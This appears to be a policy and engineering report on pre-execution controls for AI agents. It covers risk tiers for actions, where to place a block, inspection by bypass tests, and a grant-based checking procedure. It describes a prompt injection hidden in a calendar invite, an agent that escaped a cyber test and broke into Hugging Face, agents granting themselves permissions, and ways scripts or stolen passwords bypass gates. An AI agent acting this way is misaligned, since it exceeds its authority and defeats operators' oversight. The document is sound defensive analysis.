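Choosing which actions to check by sector or use ties the checks more closely to the potential harm. The EU does this with its list of high-risk uses, and the US government takes a similar approach for its own agencies. National Law Review reports that a federal memo, M-25-21, directs agencies to apply minimum practices, including pre-deployment testing and human oversight, to certain AI systems. The US National Archives will waive a practice only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written justification.

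Sector rules benefit from regulators who know the equipment. But these rules would cover a hospital agent that plans the canteen menu, and could miss a software company's agent that sends a faulty update to the hospital's machines or a furniture shop's agent that empties the shop's bank account.

Scoping by action would cover the update and the payment but not the menu. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that makes irreversible outside payments with little review belongs in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both are built on the same model. Even *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission* (Rivera, 2026), an opinion piece against new regulation, argues that the security question is whether companies properly control an agent's authority, however intelligent it is.

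Action scope can miss harm built from several permitted steps, and it does not cover harm done through advice, as when an agent tells a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse gives it. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Their tool calls may specify only where to click, so the control has to determine what the button does.

The best trigger for a control that blocks single actions is still the action's potential consequences. Sector regulators can specify which actions qualify. An energy regulator, for example, knows which circuit breakers are critical. Model size is more useful for deciding which models need review before release.

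### What existing guidance singles out

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have a person approve high-impact actions beforehand. Their examples of actions where an error would be damaging are resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

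The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, an attacker who had manipulated a payment agent could make it classify a theft as routine.

This approval advice is slightly at odds with the same document's general recommendation to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An operator who followed that recommendation strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve. The approval advice makes most sense for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies recommend. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions even in cyber defence, where speed matters a great deal.

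Singapore's advice is more specific about where people should step in. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is guidance for organisations and not a binding law. It suggests human checkpoints for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments
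- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that a user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The entry on unusual behaviour is valuable because it can cover actions that nobody thought to list. The entry on irreversible actions is so broad that, read literally, it would require human approval for every email and small payment, though elsewhere IMDA describes approval only for payments above a set amount.

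IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

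Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible and has the requester confirm that the agent's solution is right. If the requester is an impostor, that confirmation is worthless. Staff can reset the password again, but they can't recover files the impostor has already copied. Dayos audits a sample of these requests every two weeks, which could be too late to prevent the copying.

For US federal agencies, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes three levels of authority:

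1. Advisory AI reads approved information and makes suggestions, and a person acts on them. Ordinary privacy and accuracy controls are enough.
2. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a confined environment. They need short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs and approval thresholds before they enter more important systems.
3. Consequential agents can, for example, run code on live systems, alter important records or contact outsiders without review. Before an agency grants this authority, it should require independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a tested plan for incidents.

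The proposal comes from Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, and no agency has made it official policy. It also sorts agents, while a pre-execution control needs to sort actions. Much of what an agent on the third level does will still be reading files, so an agency that checked its every action would waste most of the effort.

Tsipursky's "authority statement" is easier to adopt. It would list each system's credentials, network reach, data access, rights to run code and contact outsiders, and the actions it can take without approval. An inspector could compare the list with the actual installation, and some would not match. Rivera cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions.

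### Five questions about an action

These criteria overlap, and a drafter can combine them into five questions.

- How severe is the harm if the action is wrong? Here "minor" means a nuisance or a small loss, "serious" means a substantial loss of money, privacy or service, and "grave" means death, lasting injury or damage on that scale.
- How many people could it affect? *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, keeps this separate from severity. Leaked passwords are equally sensitive whether one person or a thousand people receive them, but the scale differs. The count should include people who depend on a system that the action disturbs.
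- Can anybody undo it? *AURA-Eval* distinguishes between restoring the data and taking back the real-world consequences. A legal test should use the consequences.
- How fast does the harm spread? IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to prevent harm in real time.
- How much authority does the agent hold? This includes its access and how long it works without a human checkpoint. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats the number of steps between checkpoints as a multiplier on the probability of a harmful action.

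The test leaves out likelihood, which the cyber agencies include. Likelihood helps a company estimate how many accidents to expect, but it is less useful against an attacker, who will choose the harmful action on purpose no matter how rarely the agent would choose it by itself.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a potentially fatal action can score lower than an embarrassing one. Suppose each answer scores 0, 1 or 2. An agent that deletes a patient's penicillin allergy from a hospital record scores 2 for severity, 0 for people, 2 for irreversibility, 0 for speed and 1 for authority, for a total of 5. An agent that emails a million customers the wrong date for a sale scores 0, 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 7.

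It works better to let severity and reversibility set a starting tier:

| Harm if the action is wrong | People can put it right | People can't fully put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Free | Logged |
| Serious | Logged | Checked automatically |
| Grave | Checked automatically | Approved by a person |

The other answers can raise an action's tier. The action moves up one step if it could affect many people, another if the harm could spread before anyone could intervene, and another if the agent has wide access and works unsupervised for long stretches. These increases cannot move an action past the human approval tier.

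A ban needs its own justification. Good reasons include that the action would disable the control itself, or that a single mistaken approval could cause a catastrophe. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that detecting harm or trying to reverse it is not enough when the harm is both irreversible and beyond what an organisation can tolerate. Either the agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate system that has its own authorisation and does not use an agent.

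### Eight actions

The table applies the test to eight invented cases. The tiers assume that the agent has only the authority shown.

| Action | Severity | People affected | Can anyone undo the harm? | Speed | Agent's authority | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email without sending it | Minor | One | Yes | None | Drafts folder | Free |
| Move a team meeting and notify everyone | Minor | A few | Not fully | Slow | Staff calendar | Logged |
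| Pay a regular supplier $200 | Minor | One firm | Often not | Fast, if repeated | Payments to approved suppliers | Checked automatically |
| Email one customer's file to an outsider | Serious | One | No | Limited | Outside email | Checked automatically |
| Change a drug allergy in a hospital record | Grave | One | Not after treatment | Slow | Patient records | Approved by a person |
| Open breaker 12 | Possibly grave | A neighbourhood | Not fully | Immediate | Breaker controls | Approved by a person |
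| Order synthetic DNA | Possibly grave | Potentially millions | No | Slow at first | Laboratory's ordering account | Approved by a person |
| Give itself new permissions | Depends on what it gains | Unknown | Unreliable | Immediate | Whatever it grants itself | Forbidden |

The $200 payment starts in the "logged" tier and moves up because an agent in a loop could repeat it hundreds of times before anyone looked. A simple automatic check could match each payment to an invoice and block a second payment for the same invoice.

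The agent needs approval to open breaker 12 for work planned for tomorrow, but waiting for a person would be dangerous if Line 7 were overheating. Power companies already use protective relays, which disconnect an overloaded line without any AI. If the relays handle the emergency, the company can require approval for the agent's commands without putting the line at risk.

Synthetic DNA is harder, because the danger lies almost entirely in the sequence. Laboratories routinely order short fragments for ordinary tests. A drafter could let software automatically release orders for fragments on an approved list and require human approval for everything else. The approver would need screening software, since nobody can recognise a virus by reading thousands of letters of genetic code. The agent should not be able to place an order that matches a dangerous pathogen, even with approval. A researcher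 with a legitimate need could use a separate process with its own checks.

The ban on new permissions follows the cyber agencies' advice that developers should stop agents from changing their own privileges. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. It puts creating other agents and giving them credentials in the last class because these actions amplify what the first agent can do. Without the ban, an agent that cannot raise its own spending limit might create another agent with a higher one.

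### Where the definition can fail

A law could require approval for "critical" actions and leave a regulator to define that vague term, but the definition may take years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. She finds the same problem in OpenAI's phrase "severe risk", which the company does not define even though several of its proposed duties rely on it.

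A numerical threshold, such as "any command that disconnects 500 or more homes", is clearer because an engineer can check it against a map of the network. But this rule would not cover opening a breaker that supplies 499 homes and a dialysis clinic, so the drafter would also need to list essential services by name.

Companies can also relabel an action to escape a tier. An operator could rename a deletion "archiving", or hide a breaker command inside a script called "maintenance". The definition should therefore describe the effect on the receiving system, whatever the tool's name. Calling the product an assistant should not help either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. (The paper adds that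 access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier.)

Operators have a reason to choose the lower tier in unclear cases because it saves them time. The cyber agencies' advice protects the classification from the agent but not from the agent's owner. An outside inspector would have to sample the operator's decisions.

The California Report notes that thresholds often exempt some organisations from burdensome duties to encourage innovation. Khan warns that audit and testing requirements can make it expensive for startups to enter the market, depending on where the threshold sits and who pays. These concerns apply well to annual audits and long reports, but less to the block itself, because a five-person laboratory can order the same DNA as a large drug company.

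A rule that applies only to certain actions already spares many small firms, because a business whose agent only drafts emails has nothing to check. Rivera thinks smaller businesses can manage basic measures without "an army of compliance officers", and the measures he lists include human approval for large payments. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human review even to individuals who use agents. A law could exempt small firms from much of the paperwork and still require that their agents be blocked from taking grave actions until those actions are checked.

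A research exemption raises the same problem as the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing, and the same limit would work. The exemption should cover only effects that stay inside the test environment, so scientists could let an agent open simulated breakers without asking for approval. An exemption for everything done for the purpose of testing could have covered every attacker action in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was driven by an agent that had escaped from an internal test of cyber abilities. FedScoop's article describes roughly 17,600 such actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent eventually found a chain that worked.

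Actions are hardest to classify when their risk depends on the details of the call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents that run on small models, assigns a risk tier to each complete tool call, including the data the agent fills in. The same calendar tool can perform a low-risk search for a few entries or a higher-risk bulk export. Likewise, an agent may use the same "update record" tool to correct a patient's phone number or to delete an allergy from the record, which is riskier.

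Sometimes the tool call doesn't contain enough information to determine the tier. The command to open breaker 12 is the same whether Line 8 has spare capacity or is nearly full, so the control would have to check the state of the grid before assigning a tier. A company with poor data should use the higher tier, which gives it a reason to improve the data.

### A fixed list or a flexible standard

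A legislature could write a short list of actions that always need a check. The list might cover:

- payments above a set sum
- commands that cut off an essential supply
- changes to treatment information in medical records
- orders for synthetic DNA
- bulk deletion without a tested backup
- changes to the agent's own permissions or logs.

With a list, companies would know what to build, and an inspector could try each action and see whether the gateway stopped it. A small firm could read the whole rule in a few minutes. The list would also make it harder for a company to argue afterwards that an action had not seemed dangerous.

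The alternative to a list is a general duty to check any action that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This duty would cover inventions that nobody foresaw, and it would not require a person to approve a listed action where it was harmless. A hospital and a bank could each apply it to systems that legislators know little about.

That flexibility gives power to whoever interprets the standard. Khan observes that a body that can keep updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She was writing about rules for AI developers, but a large agent vendor could influence a regulator in the same way. US law normally requires regulators to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. This process slows regulators down but also lets companies plan.

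*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that if the categories of action are too coarse, the control blocks safe actions, while very fine categories are a burden to maintain. Its own design first applies rules that always deny, then rules that always allow, and sends the remaining actions to a person. IMDA is stricter about new types of action and suggests denying them until the operator has a policy for them.

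The fixed list is the better legal minimum, mainly because inspectors can enforce it from the start. Operators can then use the five questions to classify every other action, and should be required to write down their reasons. A regulator could add an urgent entry to the list for, say, six months while it consulted the public, and the entry would lapse unless the regulator adopted it permanently.

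## Deciding where the block sits, who runs it and who inspects it

An operator with a list of high-risk actions still has to decide where to check them. The command to open breaker 12 can pass through five places where somebody could stop it: the model provider's service, the software that runs the agent, the system that issues its credentials, the exit from the company's network, and the control system that moves the breaker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares similar placements and finds that checks closer to the equipment are harder to get around but have less information about the task and the reason for the command.

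### Five places to stop a command

The model provider's service receives the prompt and produces the tool call, so the provider can withhold a dangerous call or suspend the customer's account. It can also notice the same malicious instruction reaching many customers, which no single operator could do. But the provider has only the information the operator sends, so it can't tell whether breaker 12 feeds Line 7 or a hospital. It also can't control anything that happens without the model. If the agent writes a script that opens a breaker at 06:00, the script will run without calling the model again.

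The software that runs the agent passes each tool call to the right tool. The operator controls this software, which is usually built on a vendor's framework. It can keep a history of the task, including where each piece of information came from. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One of the invitations contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent's software can refuse because the instruction came from an invitation, not from the user. The email service would have only a valid login and an outside recipient to check, and many legitimate emails have both. The agent's software can't check calls that bypass it, for example when a second agent contacts the email service directly.

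The credential system issues the logins and digital permissions that the agent needs. The operator's IT department typically runs it, often using a cloud company's product. The system can refuse a permission, narrow it or let it expire. A stricter design keeps the credential away from the agent. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the agent gets a handle that works only through a separate broker program, and the broker uses up a single-use permit each time an action takes effect. An attacker who took over the agent would still have to go through the broker.

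Permissions are often broader than what the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to Bob. Similarly, a permission to "operate breakers" would cover breaker 21. Revoking a permission prevents later requests but does not cancel one that the agent has already sent. An agent that finds an engineer's password in a file can bypass the credential system entirely.

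The operator or its cloud host controls the network exit, where traffic leaves the operator's own computers. A firewall there can block traffic to an unfamiliar address whatever tool the agent uses, but it usually can't read encrypted traffic, so a $200 payment and a $200,000 payment to the same bank look much alike. A proxy, which receives each request and forwards it, can examine the contents if the operator sets it up to do so. Actions that stay inside the network never reach the exit, so controls there wouldn't stop a hospital agent from deleting every patient record on the hospital's own server.

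The last place for the block is the system being acted on, such as a bank, an email service or the breaker's control system. This system receives the finished command and has current data on the equipment, including the load on Line 8. Its owner controls the block and may not be the company that runs the agent. A bank, for example, can check payments from its customers' agents. Every electronic command to the system has to pass the check, whoever sent it, though a technician could still move the breaker by hand. A check at one target can't detect harm spread over several, such as ten payments, each just under the limit, made through ten different banks.

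The table traces a command to open breaker 21, which is wrong because the repair order names only breaker 12. In this example, the breaker controls are on the company's internal network.

| Where the block sits | A hosted model picks the wrong breaker | A downloaded model does the same | A script uses an engineer's stored password | An intruder's agent uses a stolen login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's service | Blocks it only if the prompt shows the right breaker | No block | Blocks it only while the model is writing the script | Blocks it only if the intruder uses the same provider |
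| Agent's software | Blocks it by checking the repair order | Blocks it the same way | Blocks it only if the software also confines scripts | No block |
| Credential system | Blocks it if the permission names breaker 12 | Blocks it the same way | No block | Blocks it only after someone reports the theft |
| Network exit | No block | No block | No block | No block |
| Breaker's control system | Blocks it by checking the repair order | Blocks it the same way | Blocks it the same way | Blocks it the same way |

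The gateway from the earlier example counts as part of the control system only if the control system refuses commands from any other source. *Mandato* (2026) describes a way to do this in which agents connect to a proxy as though it were the tool, and the real tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's verified identity.

### Models that no provider controls

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. There is then no provider between the operator and the model, and no account to suspend. The developer can take down the original file, but not the copies people have already made.

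The provider of a model hosted abroad could check its output as any other provider could. It may follow an American rule if it wants American customers, but otherwise it can ignore the rule. TJ Marlin, the security executive who supports the Kill Switch Act and runs a company that sells AI controls, told Computer Weekly that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US order can reach, so the bill "controls providers, not crime".

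A block at the target still works in both cases because it checks the command, not the model. The breaker's control system receives "breaker 21, open, 06:00" and rejects it, whether it came from a well-known American model, an anonymous download or a person.

A block at the target protects only the targets that have one. An attacker could choose a smaller company that has none, or one in a country without such a rule. The block also fails when the attacker owns the target. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus in a private laboratory won't install a block on the laboratory's machines. The nearest point that someone else controls is then a supplier, such as the company that makes the synthetic DNA, which can refuse the order.

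For grave actions, a drafter should therefore put the mandatory block at the target, and add a check in the agent's software where the reason for the action matters. Surapani and colleagues also recommend layered controls. In their salary example, only the agent's software can trace the instruction to the invitation, but if a message bypasses that software, only the email service can stop it.

Extra layers take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking an action's purpose and history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and that one task may involve hundreds of tool calls. At 100 milliseconds each, checking 200 calls would add 20 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a repair plan but would annoy users in a customer service chat, which is another reason to limit the full check to high-risk actions.

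### Who should run the control

A developer could run the control for all its customers. One careful team might do this better than thousands of small companies would, and some interventions need the developer's help anyway. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says that most companies using a model lack the technical means to build shutdown functions into it. Some already ask vendors for such functions in their contracts. But a developer has little information about each customer's equipment, and it loses money when it turns a customer away.

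The operator knows which breaker feeds the hospital and can correct a false alarm quickly. But delays also cost it money, and a manager who needs a line repaired by noon may ask a technician, who probably has the password, to switch off the check for the day.

An independent body, such as a non-profit set up by several power companies, would face less of this pressure. It could be especially useful when an action crosses company boundaries. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent in one organisation that hands work to an agent in another. The two organisations share no identity system, policy language or logs, and when one withdraws a permission, the other may never find out. An independent body could connect them. But to judge a breaker command, it would need up-to-date data about every member's grid, which would make it slower to build and more attractive to spies.

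A government could compel every company to take part and could add what its intelligence agencies know about threats, but it would be a poor choice for routine decisions. If 1,000 companies each sent 100 high-risk commands a day and an official spent one minute on each command, the government would need about 208 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and few of them would know the local network. Automating the decisions would remove most of the staff, but the government would then be running a software service that the operators could run themselves.

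A law can grant the power to require a control separately from the power to decide individual cases. The Kill Switch Act combines the two by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut a system down and, as Bhargava points out, letting the government decide when they use it. For pre-execution controls, the legislature could impose the duty, a regulator could list the actions it covers, and the operator could decide each case under those rules. An outside inspector would check that the operator's control works.

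If the government gets a power over individual cases, the law should also distinguish between refusing a command and forcing one through. An official who can only refuse could do serious damage, for instance by blocking an urgent repair. But if the official can also override a refusal, they can force commands through to any breaker the rule covers, and so can anyone who steals their login.

### The danger of a common layer

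That possibility leads to the best objection to a mandate, which is that if every company has to install the same kind of control, attackers know what to look for and one fault can affect everybody. Marlin makes the same objection to compulsory kill switches, warning that criminals might steal the switch, fake an order or hold the switch for ransom. A pre-execution control would be at least as tempting a target, because it can hold the credentials for the equipment behind it.

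American telephone networks offer a precedent. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, extended the law to many providers of internet access and internet calling.

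In early October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecoms companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). That December, Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that the hackers had hit about 80 providers in the US and abroad, and had read or listened to the communications of about 150 selected people. By November 2025, officials estimated that the campaign had affected at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025). The hackers also copied information subject to court-ordered police requests, according to a joint FBI and CISA statement quoted by TechTarget.

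A senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers got into the legally required interception systems, but that these were not necessarily their way in. At two of the companies, the hackers had been exploring other parts of the network first. The FCC says they used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The public evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than that of EPIC, an American privacy group, which argues that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system the law had required. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government had heard four years earlier that weak security in these networks had created a "perilous" situation.

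The law therefore created a valuable target for spies inside networks that were already easy to enter. A compulsory gate in front of breaker 12 could become a similar target if the rest of the company's network is poorly defended. The analogy is imperfect because a captured gate could give spies control as well as the kind of access to information that the interception systems gave them.

Government ownership would not solve the problem. In March 2026, CNN reported a breach of the FBI's systems for managing wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The FBI confirmed suspicious activity on its networks but did not confirm which systems were affected, according to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*. Salt Typhoon's suspected involvement remains unconfirmed.

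The other precedent was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for software that monitors Windows computers for intrusions. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but by then many machines had to be repaired by hand.

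A shared gate could fail in the same way. If one supplier sent a bad policy to 300 power companies and every gate began to refuse commands, all 300 companies would lose their agents at once. If the gates began to allow everything, the companies might not notice. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to release each update to a few customers first and operators to keep a way to work without the agent.

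### A common duty with different designs

Supporters of a mandate can reply that a law could require the result without specifying the technology. One power company could build its own gate, another could buy one, and a bank could add the check to its payment system. Attackers would then have no single program to break or central switch to take over.

The reply is sound but limited. CALEA already followed this approach, and Salt Typhoon still got into at least eight American communications companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the law bars police agencies from requiring or prohibiting any specific design. Companies can comply by following standards that their own industry publishes.

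Different designs may have made the hackers' work harder, but a person with knowledge of the hacks told Nextgov that the group was "not locked into a single playbook". That suggests variety can slow a well-funded state attacker without stopping it. The companies also had equipment in common, and American and allied agencies said the hackers often targeted features specific to Cisco network equipment.

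Companies that are free to choose a design may still choose the same supplier. CrowdStrike's customers had a choice of security software, and millions of their computers still failed at the same time. A regulator could track how many essential services depend on each gate supplier and limit that number, but the limit might force some hospitals to buy a worse product.

The reply also does not settle who must protect the systems around the gate. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged companies to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable inside an unsecured network. In November 2025, under a new chairman, it rescinded the ruling. The new majority said the law covers wiretaps in a certain part of the network and does not prescribe how a company manages the rest. It preferred voluntary commitments, such as fixing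 known flaws faster. According to Axios, the rollback also removed the companies' yearly attestation.

The FCC's former majority had the better engineering argument, whether or not it read the 1994 statute correctly. CISA (2025) warned in August that Chinese state hackers wanted persistent, long-term access to critical infrastructure, and an intruder with that much time can look for a way from the office computers to the gate. A new law on AI actions should explicitly require the operator to secure the systems that can alter or bypass the gate, so that this duty does not have to be inferred from the text decades later.

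### What an inspector would check

Complete mediation, the requirement that every route to an effect goes through the gate, is hard to prove from documents. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) asks the operator for a numbered list of routes and evidence that the gate blocks each one. As the paper acknowledges, this evidence covers only the listed routes, and nobody can identify every effect a machine might have by reading the source code.

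An inspector should therefore try to get around the gate. *ZeroGate* (2026) suggests a practical test for operators, which an inspector could repeat:

1. Log in with exactly the credentials the agent has and send a command straight to the target. The target should refuse it.
2. Switch the gate off and try again through the other programs that might reach the target. These include background jobs, automatic retries and scripts. All of them should fail.

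At the electricity company, the inspector would choose a breaker that can safely open, or a spare on a test bench. If the breaker moves while the gate is off, the installation fails the inspection, no matter how good the gate's rules are.

Some companies first run a gate in observation mode, where it records what it would have refused but lets everything through. *ZeroGate* describes this mode as useful for finding missing routes and mistakes, but it cannot show that the gate prevents anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes observing an action from stopping it. An inspector should ask which routes the gate only observes and exclude them from any claim about coverage.

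The agent must also be unable to change the policy. To test this, the inspector can use the agent's account to try to edit a rule, approve a request or replace the policy file. Changes to the tools also matter. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's description may stop matching what the tool does. Suppose an update to a tool called "read breaker status" lets it reset breakers too. A policy that allows the tool by name would then permit resets that nobody approved, even though the policy hasn't changed. The inspector should compare the approved versions of the policy and the tools with those that are running, and find out which employees can change them.

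Complete logs are the remaining requirement. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a program that intercepts actions can produce a signed, timestamped record of each action it allows or blocks. These records are more reliable for identifying which program acted than for identifying whose request started the task. In *Mandato*, the log covers every tool call because every call must pass through the proxy.

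A gate's log cannot reveal actions that bypassed the gate. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* notes that a signed decision does not prove that the effect took place, or that the gate checks every path. The inspector therefore needs a second record from the target. If the breakers' counters show 1,000 movements in a month and the gate approved 990, somebody has to explain the other ten. Technicians working by hand may have made eight of them, and two may have come through a route that nobody knew about.

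The second record has to exist, and sometimes it doesn't. Nextgov reported that many of the systems in the Salt Typhoon breaches lacked proper logging of device activity. The staff who run the gate should also be unable to edit the second record, since someone who can edit both logs can make them match.

### Who could certify it

A testing laboratory could certify the gate as a product, but someone also has to visit the installation to look for ways to bypass the gate. An energy regulator could inspect installations itself or accredit private inspectors who know both power equipment and software.

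Private inspectors have a conflict of interest if the operator chooses and pays them. The regulator could assign them instead, and repeat a sample of their tests. It would also have to check who owns the inspection firms. In May 2025, the FCC adopted rules to keep foreign adversaries from controlling the laboratories and certification bodies that approve communications equipment, and in September it began to withdraw recognition from some laboratories.

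Inspectors would also need a standard to test against. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the technical standards as they stood on August 16, 2026 and found no standard way to deploy a check that runs before an agent acts, though standards for identity and permissions were further along. Until such a standard exists, two honest inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same check.

Current auditing law provides only part of what an inspector needs. Surapani and colleagues judge that audit rules partly cover tamper-resistant records but do not cover enforcement at the moment of action. In the US, the FCC's order lists duties that already apply to many telecoms companies. Those that are publicly traded must describe to investors how they manage serious cyber risks and disclose major incidents. These duties give an inspector documents to start from, but do not require anyone to test whether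 a command can bypass a gate.

The EU's AI Act goes further in its requirements, which include record-keeping and human oversight. But as enacted in 2024, it lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for electricity supply, assess their own compliance without an outside body. A provider could include the bypass test in its self-assessment, but the person running it would have a reason to stop after the first clean result.

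A yearly inspection would also miss many changes. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent that installs plug-ins or connects to new tools may have different abilities by its next call. A certificate should therefore name the versions of the gate, policy and tools that the inspector tested, and lapse for any route the operator changes. The operator could rerun the bypass test automatically after each change and send the result to the regulator, leaving inspectors free to look for routes that are not on the list.

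## Checking and releasing a single action

Suppose the electricity company has put its block in the breaker's control system, and the agent sends a command to open breaker 12 at 06:00. The gate must check whether this command is allowed and ensure that nothing else runs in its place. The most detailed published procedure is EBL-Core, a specification by Wu and colleagues. It separates the decision to allow an action from the permission to carry it out, and it checks again when the agent uses that permission.

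### The procedure for breaker 12

1. The company turns the planner's request into a fixed record of intent. The record names the planner, the purpose (repairing Line 7), the equipment the agent may touch and the hours in which it may do so.
2. The agent proposes one exact action with every detail filled in. "Open whichever breaker feeds Line 7" does not qualify, because something would still have to choose the breaker after the check. The gate writes the action in a standard form and computes a digital fingerprint from it. Changing 12 to 21 would change the fingerprint.
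3. The gate tests the action against a basic policy that applies everywhere and against the company's local policy, which can add restrictions but not remove any.
4. It gathers the evidence that the policies demand, which here is the repair order, an engineer's approval and a recent meter reading from Line 8.
5. It decides, and records the decision with the fingerprints of everything it used. This record does not yet let anyone do anything.
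6. If the decision is to allow the action, the gate issues an execution grant, a short-lived permission for this one action, usable once.
7. At 06:00 the agent presents the grant. The gate repeats the checks on current information. If they pass, it marks the grant as used and opens the breaker in a single step.
8. The gate records the result, and the company compares it with the breaker's own position sensor.

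EBL-Core covers the middle of this list. It does not explain how to turn a planner's words into a record of intent. A used grant also does not prove that the breaker moved. If the mechanism jams, the grant is still used up, and the agent needs a new one to try again.

Wu and colleagues write the decision as a function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the breaker example |
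|---|---|---|
| Γ_K | The decision procedure, run under basic policy K | The gate's checking program |
| K | The basic policy, which local rules cannot weaken | No line may carry more than 100% of its capacity |
| P | The local policy | No planned switching after 07:00 |
| I | The record of intent | Prepare Line 7 for repair, between 05:00 and 07:00 |
| x | The exact action | Breaker 12, open, 06:00 |
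| Ev | The evidence | Repair order, approval, meter reading |
| Ctx | The context, meaning other facts the decision depends on | The present load on Lines 7 and 8 |
| t | The time of the decision | 05:30 |
| d | The decision | ALLOW or DENY |
| r | The reason, as a standard code | "OK", or the rule that failed |
| π | The derivation, a record of each step in the reasoning | A file that another program can verify |

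The result is ALLOW only if the inputs are complete, x falls within I, both policies permit x, and every required piece of evidence is valid. Otherwise the result is DENY, and r gives the first failure in a fixed order. The procedure may use only its listed inputs, so it can't fetch a new reading, check the time or call a language model while it runs. An inspector with the same inputs can therefore rerun the decision months later and should get the same result and reason.

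The split between K and P suits a legal mandate, because a regulator could write K and leave P to each company. Wu and colleagues express the relationship as

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

This means any action that passes both policies also passes the basic policy alone. If K limits every line to 100% of capacity, the company can set its own limit at 90%, but a local limit of 110% would have no effect. The guarantee is only as good as K, and it fails if someone at the company can replace K.

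EBL-Core puts each required piece of evidence into one of five states: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only valid evidence counts. If the repair order names Line 7 and the crew's message names Line 8, the evidence conflicts, and the breaker stays closed until somebody resolves the conflict. "Valid" means only that a record meets the policy's conditions, so a faulty meter's readings would still pass if they were signed correctly.

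### Why an approval must lapse

At 05:30, Line 8 is carrying 45% of its capacity. Opening breaker 12 would shift Line 7's load onto Line 8, adding another 30% for a total of 75%, so the gate allows the command and issues a grant that lasts until 06:05. At 05:50 a factory starts up, and Line 8 rises to 80%. By 06:00 the same command would push Line 8 to 110%. The reason for the grant no longer holds, but the grant hasn't expired and nobody has revoked it.

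Computing infrastructure has the same problem. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the example of another program changing access rules or shutting down a machine between the approval and the action. A shorter expiry time would shorten this gap but not eliminate it. Under EBL-Core, a grant also lapses when the policy, the evidence or the context changes. The agent must then resubmit the command, and at 06:00 the answer would be DENY.

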